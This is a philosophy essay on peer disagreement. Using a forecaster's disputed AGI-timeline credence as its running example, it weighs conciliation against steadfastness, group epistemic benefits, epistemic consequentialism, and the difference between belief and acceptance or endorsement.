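Lougheed, in *Disagreement and Change of View*, puts the case more generally. He worries that if conciliationists are right, people lose their justification for many of their political, ethical and religious beliefs, because intelligent and informed people dispute nearly all of them. His reply, the Benefits to Inquiry Argument, assumes for the sake of argument that conciliationists are correct, and looks for a justification they have overlooked. He finds it in the future: the epistemic benefits that will come from remaining steadfast can be the "proximate justification" for the belief now. (Catherine Elgin had hinted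 at such an argument before, though hers was about acceptance.)

This formulation leaves open who has to benefit. It could be the forecaster. Perhaps staying at 20% will make her work harder on models of stalled progress, so that in 2029 she has a much better forecast than if she had moved to 40% in 2026. She would then give up some accuracy now for more later. Or it could be her colleagues, who learn from her work while she learns little. Many of the historical cases look more like the second kind. Cocchiaro and Trpin mention the naturalists who resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Biology may have gained from having to answer them, but they died without that gain improving their own beliefs.

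A forecaster might reasonably make sacrifices for her own later knowledge, as a student puts up with a confusing course. It's harder to see why a gain in other people's knowledge would justify her in being less accurate, although a community might well be grateful to her. An argument from group benefit has to justify this second kind of sacrifice, unless the forecaster can show that she will share in what the group learns.

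Lougheed thinks the most serious objection is that future benefits make a belief practically rational but not epistemically rational, because only the evidence someone has now is relevant to how she should assess it. He also limits the argument to "inquiry beliefs", which people hold in the course of research, and says that extending it further would require much more empirical information. This limit is a problem for a timeline forecaster. Her credence about 2032 is an inquiry belief while she is building models, but she has the same credence when she decides whether to retrain, or when a minister asks her how long the country has. A justification that holds only in research doesn't settle what she should believe when she advises the minister, and she can't reasonably believe 20% in one context and 40% in the other.

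### When agreement changes the verdict

Conciliation can also interfere with a group's priorities about which mistakes to avoid, regardless of how hard its members work. Groups often have to turn their members' opinions into a single verdict, and they choose a rule for doing so that reflects those priorities. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, give three examples. A jury convicts only if every juror believes the defendant is guilty, because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. An anti-terror unit treats a threat as real if even one member believes in it, because missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. A quiz team that gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer goes with the majority.

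A rule for turning individual judgments into a group belief can be described by two probabilities. The group's positive reliability is the probability that it believes a claim if the claim is true, and its negative reliability is the probability that it doesn't believe the claim if it is false. Suppose nine people judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. If the group believes a claim only when all nine do, its negative reliability is above 99.99% but its positive reliability is only about 4%. If it goes with the majority, both are about 90%.

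Now suppose that ten such people require unanimity. Five lean strongly towards thinking a claim is true and five lean slightly towards thinking it is false, so the group has no verdict. They then tell one another their credences and split the difference, which leaves all ten slightly in favour of the claim, and the group now believes it unanimously. But five equally reliable people had judged each way, so if the claim was as likely as not to begin with, the new verdict has a 50% chance of being false. Conciliation has removed most of the protection that the unanimity rule gave against false verdicts. Before they conciliated, the group could have reached a false verdict on a claim only if all ten members had got it wrong, which has a probability of about six in a million.

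The forecaster and her colleague fit this pattern in reverse, since she is far below 50% and he is slightly above it. Suppose they are a panel of two that announces only what both members think more likely than not. At first they can announce nothing about whether AGI will arrive by 2032. Once both have moved to 40%, they announce that it will not. Under the anti-terror unit's rule, conciliating would have the opposite effect. His initial 60% is enough to trigger a warning to the government, but after they conciliate, neither of them triggers one.

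In both panels, though, the verdict depends on whether the colleague changes his mind. The forecaster is below 50% whether she stays at 20% or moves to 40%, so her choice makes no difference. If these cases give anyone a reason to be steadfast, it is the person with the shorter timeline. He could cause the problem without going as far as splitting the difference, because moving just over a quarter of the way towards her takes him below 50%.

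Conciliation can even reverse a majority. Suppose five people slightly favour a claim and four are strongly against it. After averaging, all nine are slightly against it. If each person's initial view is right 70% of the time, the original majority verdict had a 70% chance of being true and the new one has a 30% chance. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen caution that this result depends on confident people being no more reliable than hesitant ones. If confidence is a sign of reliability, the four may have been the better guides, and the problems for unanimity and for the anti-terror rule become milder but don't go away.

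They don't think any of this refutes conciliationism, and their suggested remedy leaves it in place. The group should pool its members' first-order judgments, which in the forecasters' case are their own-evidence estimates. The panel would apply its rule to 20% and 60%, even though both forecasters had moved to 40%. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen admit that it may be hard to get such judgments out of people in practice. A forecaster who has read her colleagues' models for years may not know what she would have thought without them. But that is a reason to write the estimate down early, and she can do that without continuing to believe it. (A panel that simply reports the average of its members' probabilities doesn't have the problem at all, since it reports 40% before and after.)

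### Ferguson and Giesecke

Cocchiaro and Trpin go further than the voting cases. They think scientists are under real pressure both to conciliate and to hold firm, and that neither norm can be reduced to the other. Their main example comes from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson, a mathematical biologist who led the Covid-19 response team at Imperial College London, and Johan Giesecke, an emeritus professor in Stockholm who advised Sweden's public health agency, disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether severe measures such as closing schools would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run. Both had roughly the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither gave way.

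Cocchiaro and Trpin reject the excuses each man had for ignoring the other. In April 2020 Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him. But much of the research had not yet been peer reviewed, so it was hard to know what most epidemiologists thought, and the ones he knew may have shared his assumptions, in which case their agreement counted for less. Either man could also have said that the evidence was thin enough to allow more than one rational reading, and timeline forecasters could plausibly say the same. But even if two different estimates of a death rate are equally rational, they can't be equally accurate unless they miss by the same amount, so a scientist who cares about accuracy still has to take a peer's estimate into account.

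The pressure to conciliate therefore remains, but Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that the two men's stubbornness may have encouraged different lines of research and helped two public health strategies get a real test, which could be very useful in the next pandemic. They think the case for holding firm is stronger when people expect more evidence, when it keeps the community from dropping a hypothesis too early, or when a dispute comes from a difference in method, as they think the dispute over how much the climate warms in response to carbon dioxide does. The case for conciliating is stronger on simple matters of fact, or when the two sides are describing different parts of the same thing. They give a dispute about Covid vaccines as an example of the latter, because some researchers were measuring how well the vaccines protect people and others were asking whether vaccinated people take more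 risks.

Urgency can favour either response, depending on how much evidence there is and how harmful a mistake would be. They also observe that whether scientists give way is affected by their values, since one may put caution first and another personal freedom. They offer this mainly as a description, and leave open whether such values ever make steadfastness epistemically rational.

The prospect of much more evidence before the end of 2032 gives the forecaster less reason to hold firm than it seems to, though it may be her best argument. Cocchiaro and Trpin worry that a community will settle on a false answer and stop looking. Two forecasters who agree on 40% still regard the question as open, and either can change her forecast as soon as new evidence appears. Cocchiaro and Trpin's other condition, that steadfastness must keep a hypothesis under consideration, fails on any panel where 20%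 is an ordinary forecast.

They also give two different verdicts on Ferguson and Giesecke. At one point they say that steadfast scientists may be epistemically at fault as individuals, "but excusably so", and later they say that the two men may well have been epistemically rational. Someone who misses a meeting because she has concussion has an excuse, while someone who misses it to pull a child out of a river has a justification, because missing it was the right thing to do. If the benefits of a scientist's stubbornness only excuse it, others should not blame her and may even be glad of her, but she still has the wrong credence. The forecaster's third step is that she is justified, which requires more than an excuse.

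The stakes also count against her, because a community may learn a lot from a mistaken forecast that harms other people. Cocchiaro and Trpin say scientists have to consider what happens when governments act on their views, and they cite research on Sweden which concluded that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll.

### Conciliation as a rule for belief

It has become harder to remove the conflict by arguing that conciliationism is mistaken. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the view by breaking it into four claims, using an example of two equally good copy-editors who count different numbers of mistakes in the same article. Two of the claims are a definition of peers and a version of Christensen's independence requirement. The other two are that peers' opinions deserve equal weight and that evidence that one's reasoning may be unreliable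 should affect the belief based on that reasoning.

Adam Elga's argument for equal weight applies uncomfortably well to forecasting. Suppose that whenever the editors disagree, one of them is 70% sure that she is right. After a long run of articles that nobody has checked, she would be almost certain that she was the better editor, with no evidence except her own opinion. Elga thought this absurd. Forecasters who disagree about the 2030s can go years without anybody checking their answers, so they have plenty of time to build up the same unsupported confidence in their own judgment.

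The claim about unreliability is the most doubtful of the four. In Justin's example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that she may be short of oxygen. Oxygen shortage makes pilots' calculations unreliable but leaves them feeling clear-headed. It seems reckless for her to stay as confident as before, but some philosophers hold that if her calculation was in fact correct, she should believe the result. Others think she faces a real dilemma, in which every response is faulty in some way. Justin leaves this unresolved and argues only that if evidence of unreliability should change our beliefs at all, conciliationism probably follows.

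He doesn't discuss benefits to the group, but his four claims make it easier to see where such benefits would have to come in. The claims concern how likely each person is to be right, not the effects of holding a belief, and the forecaster's usefulness to her field doesn't change that likelihood. She could reject the claim about unreliability and stay at 20%, but her reason would be that her colleague's opinion had no bearing on the matter, and she could stay for that reason even if her field gained nothing. The claims also don't require her to abandon a model or keep quiet at a conference. A conciliationist can therefore accept everything the experiments show about the value of argument and still say that her credence should be 40%.

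### The premise that does the work

Suppose the circumstances favour the forecaster's argument as much as possible. Nobody else on her panel is below 50%, the discussion is going well, her colleagues respond to good arguments, and she knows from experience that she stops looking for evidence once she has compromised. Then the first two steps of her argument may both be true. To reach the third, she has to add that when keeping a credence helps a group learn, its holder has an epistemic reason to keep it, and that this reason is strong enough to outweigh the evidence from her colleague's 60% that she may be wrong.

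The argument depends on that addition. The card experiments and the voting cases can show at most that a benefit exists and how large it is. Hallsson and Lougheed both accept some version of the addition's first half, that the benefit is an epistemic reason. The second half, about how strong that reason is, would have to be settled case by case, and nobody has a common scale for comparing a panel's gain in understanding with one member's twenty points of misplaced confidence.

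The addition would also justify more than the forecaster wants. She set out to defend 20% because her own evidence supports it. But if usefulness to the group is a reason for having a credence, that reason doesn't favor 20% in particular. Perhaps she would search even harder at 10%, and her colleagues would gain more from it. She would then have the same kind of reason to move further from her colleague, to a number that neither her evidence nor his supports.

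## Why a benefit is not evidence

Lougheed expected critics to object that future benefits, like a bribe, can make a belief practically rational at most. The natural defence is that the forecaster gains knowledge, not money. But in a 1978 lecture, Roderick Firth described a believer who also stands to gain knowledge and whose belief still seems irrational, which casts doubt on this defence.

### The atheist's grant

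Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, retells the case with a scientist who, after long thought, has concluded that God doesn't exist. Her only chance of funding is a religious organisation that gives grants only to believers. She is too bad a liar to fool the review board, so she would have to actually believe. With the money, she could do research that would give her many new true beliefs about important matters and correct many of her false ones.

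Berker expects most people to agree that she would not be rational or justified in believing in God on this basis. But if what matters is having many true beliefs and few false ones, adopting the belief would be well worth it.

He blames what he calls epistemic teleology, which others call epistemic consequentialism. On this view, what a thinker should believe depends on what brings about more of what is good for her to have, usually true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* sums this up in the slogan that the epistemic good is prior to the epistemic right. Many epistemologists find the view attractive, since it is hard to say what the rules of good reasoning are for if following them doesn't get us accurate beliefs.

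Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, has the same structure in ethics. It has trouble explaining why a doctor shouldn't kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. John Rawls and others objected that such theories ignore the separateness of persons, and Berker objects that epistemic teleology ignores the separateness of propositions. Believing in God might greatly improve the scientist's knowledge of chemistry, but that has no bearing on whether she is justified in believing it. Berker allows that it is sometimes right to harm one person to help many, but he thinks it is never right, in assessing a single belief, to set a loss of truth on one question against gains on others.

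The forecaster could answer that her case is different because her credence and the knowledge it would produce are both about AGI timelines, while the scientist's religious belief has nothing to do with her research. Berker says in a footnote that it is just as irrelevant whether a belief now would help someone reach the truth later about the same proposition. That seems right. A chemistry teacher may have good reason to let beginners believe that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, since they will understand the real theory sooner. But a beginner who knows that the picture is false can't cite the understanding she would gain later as grounds for believing it now.

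Some teleologists would avoid Firth's case by counting only what a person believes now. Richard Foley, for example, describes the goal as now believing truths and now not believing falsehoods, which makes the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker sees no good reason for this restriction. People who deliberate usually want to reach the right answer even if it takes a while. The restriction would also defeat the forecaster's argument, since all the benefits she hopes for lie in the future.

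Nor does it get rid of every bad bargain. Imagine three claims that look equally plausible, and a friend who knows the answer and says that exactly one of them is false. Someone who goes on believing all three has two true beliefs and one false one, all at the same moment. Berker thinks she should suspend judgment until she can tell which claim is the weakest. (If one false belief is bad enough to cancel two true ones, a longer list of claims brings the problem back.)

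### When other people gain

Firth's scientist gets the new knowledge herself, whereas much of the benefit the forecaster cites would go to her own colleagues. In a closer version of the example, the scientist is about to retire. Believing in God would win her a grant to pay for her younger colleagues' research, and they would make the discoveries.

This makes her more generous, but it doesn't make her belief more reasonable. If anything, her belief seems less reasonable, because she no longer gets the later true beliefs that were supposed to compensate her. Someone who approves of what she does is probably approving of an action, and that approval isn't evidence that her belief is true.

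According to Berker, most philosophers who treat true belief as the goal count only the believer's own beliefs. On their view the panel's gain doesn't count, so the forecaster has a weaker case than the atheist. She needs a version of the view that counts everyone's beliefs.

She also can't defend her credence by saying that we should assess the panel instead. Under the independence thesis, a good panel can include a member whose credence is irrational, so showing that the panel is good wouldn't show that her credence is rational.

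### Scoring a credence

The scientist either believes in God or doesn't, whereas the forecaster assigns a probability. A common measure of a probability's accuracy is the Brier score. A person with credence q in an event scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. At 20%, the forecaster scores 0.64 if AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and 0.04 if it doesn't.

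Let p be the overall credence that her total evidence supports, including her colleague's opinion. The expected loss from holding q is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. So if she cares only about her expected score, she should hold the credence her evidence supports. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper". If she ought to split the difference with her colleague, p is 0.4. Her expected loss is then 0.24 if she moves to 40% and 0.28 if she stays at 20%, a difference of 0.04.

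Now add the panel. Suppose its members learn more the further she stays below p, and that the gain, in the same units as the Brier score, is λ(p − q). (This formula is invented, and nobody has measured λ for a real panel.) Subtracting the gain from her expected loss gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − λ(p − q)

The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at q = p − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the best credence is 0.4 − 0.2, or 20%. She loses 0.04 in accuracy and the panel gains 0.08, so the total falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

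The formula gives 20%, her current credence, only because λ has a convenient value, so it doesn't prove that she should stay where she is. If λ were 0.2, the best credence would be 30%, and if it were 0.6, it would be 10%. The formula doesn't include the estimate based on her own evidence. Her total evidence supports 40% in all these cases, so she and her critics can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the λ term belongs in the assessment of a belief.

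Suppose she acts on the result and really does come to have an overall credence of 20%. If she repeats the calculation with 20% as the probability of the event and λ still at 0.4, the best credence is zero. She can avoid this only by continuing to use 40% in the calculation. But the probability she uses to work out what to expect is, more or less, her credence, so the 20% would be only a figure she displays.

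The added term can also become very large once everybody's beliefs count. A total gain of 0.08 is less than 0.01 each for nine colleagues, and less than 0.0001 each for a thousand readers. A forecaster with a big audience could therefore have reason to hold almost any credence, however badly it fitted her evidence, as long as it left each reader very slightly better informed.

### The children in the summerhouse

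The λ term is a crude way to add the group's interests to the sum. Hilary Greaves showed in 2013 that a similar problem arises even when only accuracy counts. She was studying epistemic decision theory, which treats credences as options and looks for the ones with the best expected accuracy. In her puzzle cases, a person's credences affect what is true, or are at least evidence about it.

In one of them, Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each will come out to play with probability 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her.

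If Emily believes her eyes, q is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 50%, which gives an expected Brier loss of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, she loses 1 on that question, but all ten will certainly come out and she can predict this with no further loss, so her total is 1. For credences in between, the expected total is 1 + 3q − 1.5q², which rises from q = 0 to q = 1. With four children in the summerhouse, her expected total would be the same whatever she believed, and with more than four she does best by denying what she sees.

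Hardly anyone thinks it would be rational for Emily to take this deal. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it would cause, could be adapted to handle most of her puzzle cases well. But no epistemic decision theory seemed able to match our judgments about all of them, and she took this to support the view that epistemic consequentialism doesn't fit what we ordinarily mean by rational belief.

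The forecaster's colleagues are roughly like the ten children, since her credence on one question affects how accurate some other beliefs are. Her error would be much smaller than Emily's, and a credence of 20% isn't absurd in the way that believing "there is no child" is. She would therefore give up less accuracy than Emily, but the panel's gain still isn't evidence that AGI will come late.

Being confident of something can sometimes make it more likely to be true. A climber who is sure she can jump a gap may be more likely to clear it, and if she knows this, her confidence is part of her evidence that she will. The forecaster's confidence gives her no such evidence, because her private opinion about 2032 presumably has no effect on when AGI arrives.

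### Asking whether to believe

Nishi Shah and J. David Velleman, in *Doxastic deliberation*, connect the reason a benefit seems so irrelevant here with what belief is. On their account, to think of an attitude as a belief, rather than as an assumption or something imagined, is to think of it as regulated for truth and as correct if and only if it is true. They use this to explain why, in conscious deliberation, the question of whether to believe a claim gives way to the question of whether it is true, a feature they call transparency. Shah had written in an earlier article, quoted by Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) in *The transparent failure of norms*, that whether to believe something is "settled by, and only by" resolving whether it is true.

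A credence of 20% isn't true or false, so the point has to be adjusted for forecasters. The nearest equivalent is that a forecaster who asks how confident she should be that AGI will arrive by 2032 ends up asking how likely it is. To answer that, she will look at benchmark results, company revenues and her colleague's estimate of 60%. Knowing how lively next month's panel discussion will be won't help her. Once she has decided that the event is 40% likely, she seems to have no further question about whether to be 40% confident.

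It is less clear what transparency proves. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof accept that it needs explaining but doubt that a norm built into belief explains it. Others trace it to the aim people adopt when they deliberate about what to believe. If that explanation is complete, transparency describes only what happens during such deliberation, and leaves open whether usefulness could justify a belief reached in another way. Hallsson's partisan reasoner, for example, stays confident because she looks for arguments on her own side, without asking whether confidence would be useful.

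A person can also have a reason she can't act on directly. Someone with an exam in the morning has a good reason to be asleep, but she can't fall asleep by reflecting on it. Similarly, the panel's benefit may be a reason for the forecaster to be at 20%, even if she can't talk herself into 20% by thinking about the panel. Transparency creates a presumption against counting the benefit as a reason, but a philosopher who thinks usefulness can justify a belief has ways to resist it.

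### Belief without special rules

Pragmatists about belief resist it openly. Susanna Rinard, as Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, describes her position, denies that there is any distinction between pragmatic and epistemic rationality. If the same reasons bear on believing as on acting, the forecaster no longer has to show that a benefit to her panel is an epistemic reason. She only has to show that it is a good one. (Fleisher himself thinks that the health of inquiry supplies "extrinsic epistemic reasons", but for an attitude other than belief. He finds it plausible that accuracy governs credence.)

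Miriam McCormick holds a related view. *Believing Against the Evidence*, Syndicate's online symposium on her book of that name, presents her as arguing that belief needs no separate ethics. She thinks practical and theoretical norms both depend on what it takes to live well, and that people are responsible for their beliefs in much the way they are responsible for their actions. One can accept only part of this view. Ema Sullivan-Bissett calls McCormick's case against a special norm for belief excellent, but defends transparency in the same symposium.

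If pragmatism is right, the forecaster has her missing premise, but many other considerations count too. If benefits to the panel matter, so do the harm to a minister who plans for the wrong decade, the forecaster's salary and her peace of mind. A donor who offered to fund the panel for ten years if she became 70% confident would be giving her a reason to become so. The pragmatist can say that other considerations outweigh the offer, but not that it is the wrong kind of consideration. On this view, she might be justified in holding 20%, 40% or 70%, and she can't find out which by looking only at what the group learns.

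Many people will take the donor's offer as a reason to reject pragmatism, though they might grant that part of the view is plausible. The consequences surely matter to what the forecaster should do about her beliefs, all things considered. But when the panel asks whether her 20% is justified, it usually wants to know how seriously to take the number.

### Accepting the bargain

Epistemic consequentialists can exclude the donor's money because they count only effects on knowledge or accuracy. Several of them, including Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, Jeff Dunn and Daniel Singer, accept some of the trade-offs that Berker thinks nobody should. If a theory explains enough of what we think about good reasoning, it may be worth giving up an intuition about an unusual case like the sponsored scientist's. Utilitarians have long made similar arguments about hard cases in ethics.

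A consequentialist could also say that the intuition has another source. Perhaps we react badly to the atheist because people who believe what benefits them are usually unreliable, and it is hard to set that aside for one unusually fortunate case. This explanation has some merit, but it doesn't explain why her belief still looks unjustified after we stipulate that she will never again believe something because it benefits her.

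Accepting trade-offs doesn't yet get the forecaster to 20%. She needs a theory that counts other people's beliefs, and a real benefit of more than 0.04 on the Brier scale. She also has to compare staying at 20% with the alternatives, which consequentialists insist on. The formula above assumed that the panel's gain depends on what she believes. If it depends instead on a figure r that she publishes, clearly marked as her own-evidence estimate, the quantity to minimise is

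(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − λ(p − r)

She can now choose q and r separately. If q is 40%, r is 20% and λ is 0.4, the total is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, which beats the 0.20 she would get by believing 20%. A consistent consequentialist should therefore tell her to move to 40% and publish both figures, unless she can't do the useful work without the belief.

### A policy of holding firm

A more cautious defence is that a policy of steadfastness is good for inquiry, and that each steadfast belief, including her 20%, is justified by following the policy rather than by its own results. Rule consequentialists argue similarly about promises. They think a person should keep a promise even when breaking it might do more good than harm, because a general practice of keeping promises has better results.

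Process reliabilism, a well-known theory in epistemology developed by Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. Firth's case, in which holding a belief helps a scientist win a grant that later leads to true discoveries, doesn't trouble most reliabilists, because they count only the beliefs that a process produces immediately.

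Berker answers with a case about prime numbers. Whenever a man considers whether a natural number is prime, he believes that it isn't. His method is very reliable because primes get rarer as numbers get larger. It is right for about 92% of the numbers up to a million, and for a higher percentage if the range is extended. When he considers 7, he believes that it is not prime. Berker takes it as obvious that this belief is unjustified, however reliable the method is overall. A reliabilist can reply that the man's real method is narrower than "say no to every number", but Berker thinks that somebody could construct a similar case for any method, however narrowly the reliabilist describes it.

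The forecaster's policy also has a worse record than the man's, at least on her own question. If AGI arrives by the end of 2032, she and her colleague will lose 0.64 and 0.16 by holding firm, an average of 0.40, but each would lose 0.36 if both had moved to 40%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, they will lose an average of 0.20 by holding firm, but each would lose 0.16 if both had moved. Holding firm raises their average loss by 0.04 in either case, regardless of which of them is the better forecaster. In general, the increase is the square of half the distance between the two estimates, so a practice in which everybody holds firm is less accurate in the short run than one in which pairs of forecasters meet in the middle.

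A reliabilist who counts only immediate results will therefore see nothing in favour of steadfastness. To count the panel's later discoveries, the forecaster has to drop the restriction to immediate results, which protected reliabilism from Firth's case. She then has to explain why "hold firm when it helps the group" is an acceptable policy but "believe whatever wins research grants" is not, even though both might add a lot to knowledge.

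She would also have to show that her policy does better than its rivals, such as following the evidence, including evidence from peers, while still testing unpopular hypotheses. In the simulations of Justin and colleagues, a small amount of deliberate exploration removed the advantage of steadfast belief. Teleology doesn't have to favour steadfastness either. As *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* points out, a teleologist can hold that people ought to believe what fits their evidence because this gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. By that rule, the forecaster should be at 40%.

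### Getting oneself to believe

Firth's scientist does have a reason to do something. She could go to services, spend her evenings with devout friends and avoid the books that made her an atheist. If a pill would make her believe in God, the grant might even be a good reason to take it. These are actions, and nobody disputes that good results can justify an action. It is a separate question whether the belief she ends up with is justified, and someone who thinks that only evidence bears on that will say that it isn't, although she was right to take the pill. (A thoroughgoing pragmatist won't accept the separation. For her, a good enough reason to get oneself to believe something is already a reason to believe it.)

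The student who needs to sleep is in a similar position, except that sleep, unlike a belief, can't be unjustified. Her exam gives her a reason to turn off the light and put her phone in another room. The forecaster can legitimately do the equivalent. If she thinks she works best before she knows what others think, she can ask her colleague not to tell her his estimate until she finishes her model. Her 20% would then be the right credence for the evidence she had. A panel could make this a rule for everyone and lose only a little time.

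Once she has heard that he says 60%, she has stranger options, such as trying to forget it or surrounding herself with people who expect slow progress until his opinion no longer troubles her. If this worked, she would sincerely tell the minister 20% and be unable to warn him that she had arranged to believe it. The method also works only if she forgets why she used it. If she doubts her 20%, a reminder of the evidence for slow progress may well make her surer of it, but a reminder that she holds it because it is good for the panel gives her no reason to think AGI is any further away. It will probably make her wonder what she would have thought otherwise.

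## Accepting a view without believing it

A forecaster can work as though progress will be slow without believing that it will, so she doesn't need to try to forget her colleague's 60%. People often reason from claims they doubt. Philosophers call this accepting a claim, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Feelings and policies

Most discussions of this idea start from L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. He holds that believing something means being disposed to feel that it is so, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what else to think or do. People can choose to adopt or drop such a policy, but they can't choose what they feel to be true.

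Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, illustrates the difference by imagining that she believes frogs are dangerous but accepts that they aren't. In her example, a frog frightened her when she was small, and she still can't help feeling that frogs are dangerous. But she considers the fear unfounded, so she lets her toddler wade in a frog pond and leaves frogs out of her worries about summer camp.

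Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, uses "accepting a theory" to mean believing that it is right about everything observable and committing oneself to working within it. A scientist can accept a theory in this sense without believing what it implies about unobservable things such as electrons. This wouldn't help the forecaster, because the arrival of AGI would be observable. She couldn't accept a theory on which AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2032 without believing that it won't.

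Michael Bratman's notion is closer to Cohen's. It concerns what people take for granted when they plan, which can change from one situation to the next while their beliefs stay the same. Someone budgeting for building work may assume that every contractor will charge the top of his estimate, even though she thinks this unlikely, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. Practical reasons like hers are good reasons for acceptance in Bratman's sense, and a donor's money could presumably be one too. A forecaster who wants to appeal only to what her field will learn needs a narrower notion. Elgin's counts only premises that people adopt for cognitive purposes, which excludes anything they accept because it is consoling or amusing.

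### What peers can choose

Elgin thinks the debate about peer disagreement focuses on the wrong attitude, belief. Conciliationists and their opponents both advise people on what to believe, but she argues that nobody can follow this advice because belief isn't voluntary.

Her most striking example is David Lewis, who held that infinitely many other worlds exist and are just as real as this one. She considers him a far better philosopher than herself and admits that she can't refute him. But she finds the view incredible, and since nobody is obliged to do what they can't, she concludes that she has no obligation to defer to him, or even to suspend judgment and allow that he might be right. She treats ordinary disputes the same way. The evidence leaves one paleontologist believing that the Neanderthals died out and another believing that they have living descendants, and neither chose to be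 moved that way. She compares arguing about whether they should suspend belief to arguing about whether she should be less than six feet tall.

This proves less than it seems to. Elgin allows that people can assess beliefs they don't control, much as they can regret that it rained on a parade without blaming anyone. A conciliationist can therefore say that the forecaster's evidence supports a credence of 40%, and that if she is stuck at 20%, her credence is wrong even though she can't help it. Still, the shift to acceptance lets her reasons apply, because the good of the panel can be a reason to adopt a policy even though it can't make AGI seem less likely to her.

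It also shows a drawback of giving way. Suppose a paleontologist, Jack, stops accepting that the Neanderthals were an evolutionary dead end because his peer Jill disagrees. He also has peers who disagree with him about how Neanderthals made tools, organised their communities and how well they resisted disease. If he gives up every disputed claim, he has hardly anything left to reason from, and if his whole field does the same, inquiry stalls. This problem is acute for timeline forecasters, because they can't run a model without a number for every parameter. Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time for AI's boost to programmers, and he may have accepted that figure more than he felt it to be true.

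Elgin concludes that when the evidence is inconclusive and both sides are competent, a community may do best if each side keeps accepting its own position. For example, materialists, who think the mind is wholly physical, may have to accept materialism wholeheartedly and develop it as far as they can before anyone finds out whether it can explain consciousness.

Kraay, in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, restates the dispute in Elgin's terms. Suppose someone accepts a claim, learns that another person accepts its denial, and has no reason to think herself more likely to be right. A conciliationist about acceptance holds that she should accept the claim to a lesser degree, since people can be more or less willing to rely on a premise. Elgin denies that the person always has to do this. Kraay points out that Elgin permits holding firm but doesn't require it, so no one has to put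 her group's search for the truth ahead of her own.

One objection is that the group would gain just as much if its members merely entertained unpopular ideas. Kraay answers with research on devil's advocates, including a 2001 study in which Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with genuine dissenters did better than groups where someone played that role. Nemeth and colleagues suspected that people who hear a devil's advocate feel they have considered the alternatives and become surer of what they already thought. But neither this study nor a similar experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested people who accept a claim without believing it. If belief made the difference, such people may do no better than devil's advocates.

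### Ellie and the moths

Fleisher describes a kind of acceptance specifically for researchers, which he calls endorsement. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A new hypothesis, not yet tested in behavioural studies, is that the moths use them to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling hypothesis because hardly anyone is working on it. She collects evidence for it, answers objections, and sometimes asserts in print that it is true, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

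Fleisher thinks Ellie is an excellent researcher and that belief can't explain why. He lists seven conditions for endorsing a claim within a field of research:

1. The researcher is disposed to assert the claim or otherwise express commitment to it.
2. She takes herself to be obliged to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research programme partly around it.
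5. Her commitment is resilient, so that it can survive serious objections and contrary evidence.
6. She regards the claim as a live option, meaning that she doesn't know it to be false.
7. Her aim in endorsing it is to promote healthy inquiry.

In later articles he treats these conditions as typical of endorsement, so an endorser need not meet all of them. The first five apply only within the field. The sixth distinguishes Ellie from an engineer who designs a bridge using Newton's mechanics, knowing it is false but close enough. It also rules out endorsing the denial of human-caused climate change.

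Ellie may endorse a theory she thinks is probably false, which is the important difference between endorsement and belief. Fleisher compares this to guessing. A person who guesses hopes to be right but doesn't expect to be right reliably, and nobody criticises her for that.

She can also accept a view for reasons that wouldn't support believing it. An intrinsic epistemic reason indicates that a claim is true, as evidence does, or concerns something truth requires, such as consistency. An extrinsic epistemic reason is a reason to adopt a claim because doing so helps inquiry. One such reason is that a theory is easy to test, which isn't a sign of truth, since most testable theories have turned out to be false. Another is that few people are working on it. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, renames these "inquisitive reasons" and adds that a theory's suggesting new lines of research can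 be one, as when chemists pictured Dalton's atoms as billiard balls or pieces of shot. In Fleisher's view, even Firth's atheist might reasonably endorse theism for the sake of later discoveries, though endorsing it alone wouldn't win her the grant.

Critics may say that these are ordinary practical reasons with an epistemic benefit. Suppose hunger makes people think less well, and the laboratory that works on theory A is next to a good sandwich shop. A researcher who endorses A will eat better and think better, which will benefit inquiry, but the sandwiches don't seem to be an epistemic reason to endorse A.

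Fleisher replies with an analogy to chess. Wanting to impress a friend is not a chess reason to castle, because it has nothing to do with winning. Suppose a player could reveal a frightening tattoo on his arm by moving his rook across the board, which would make his opponent play timidly. This would help him win, but it still isn't a chess reason for the move, because intimidation is no part of the game. Similarly, an extrinsic epistemic reason has to promote the goals of inquiry in a way that meets the field's own standards. A sensible division of research meets those standards, unlike living near a sandwich shop.

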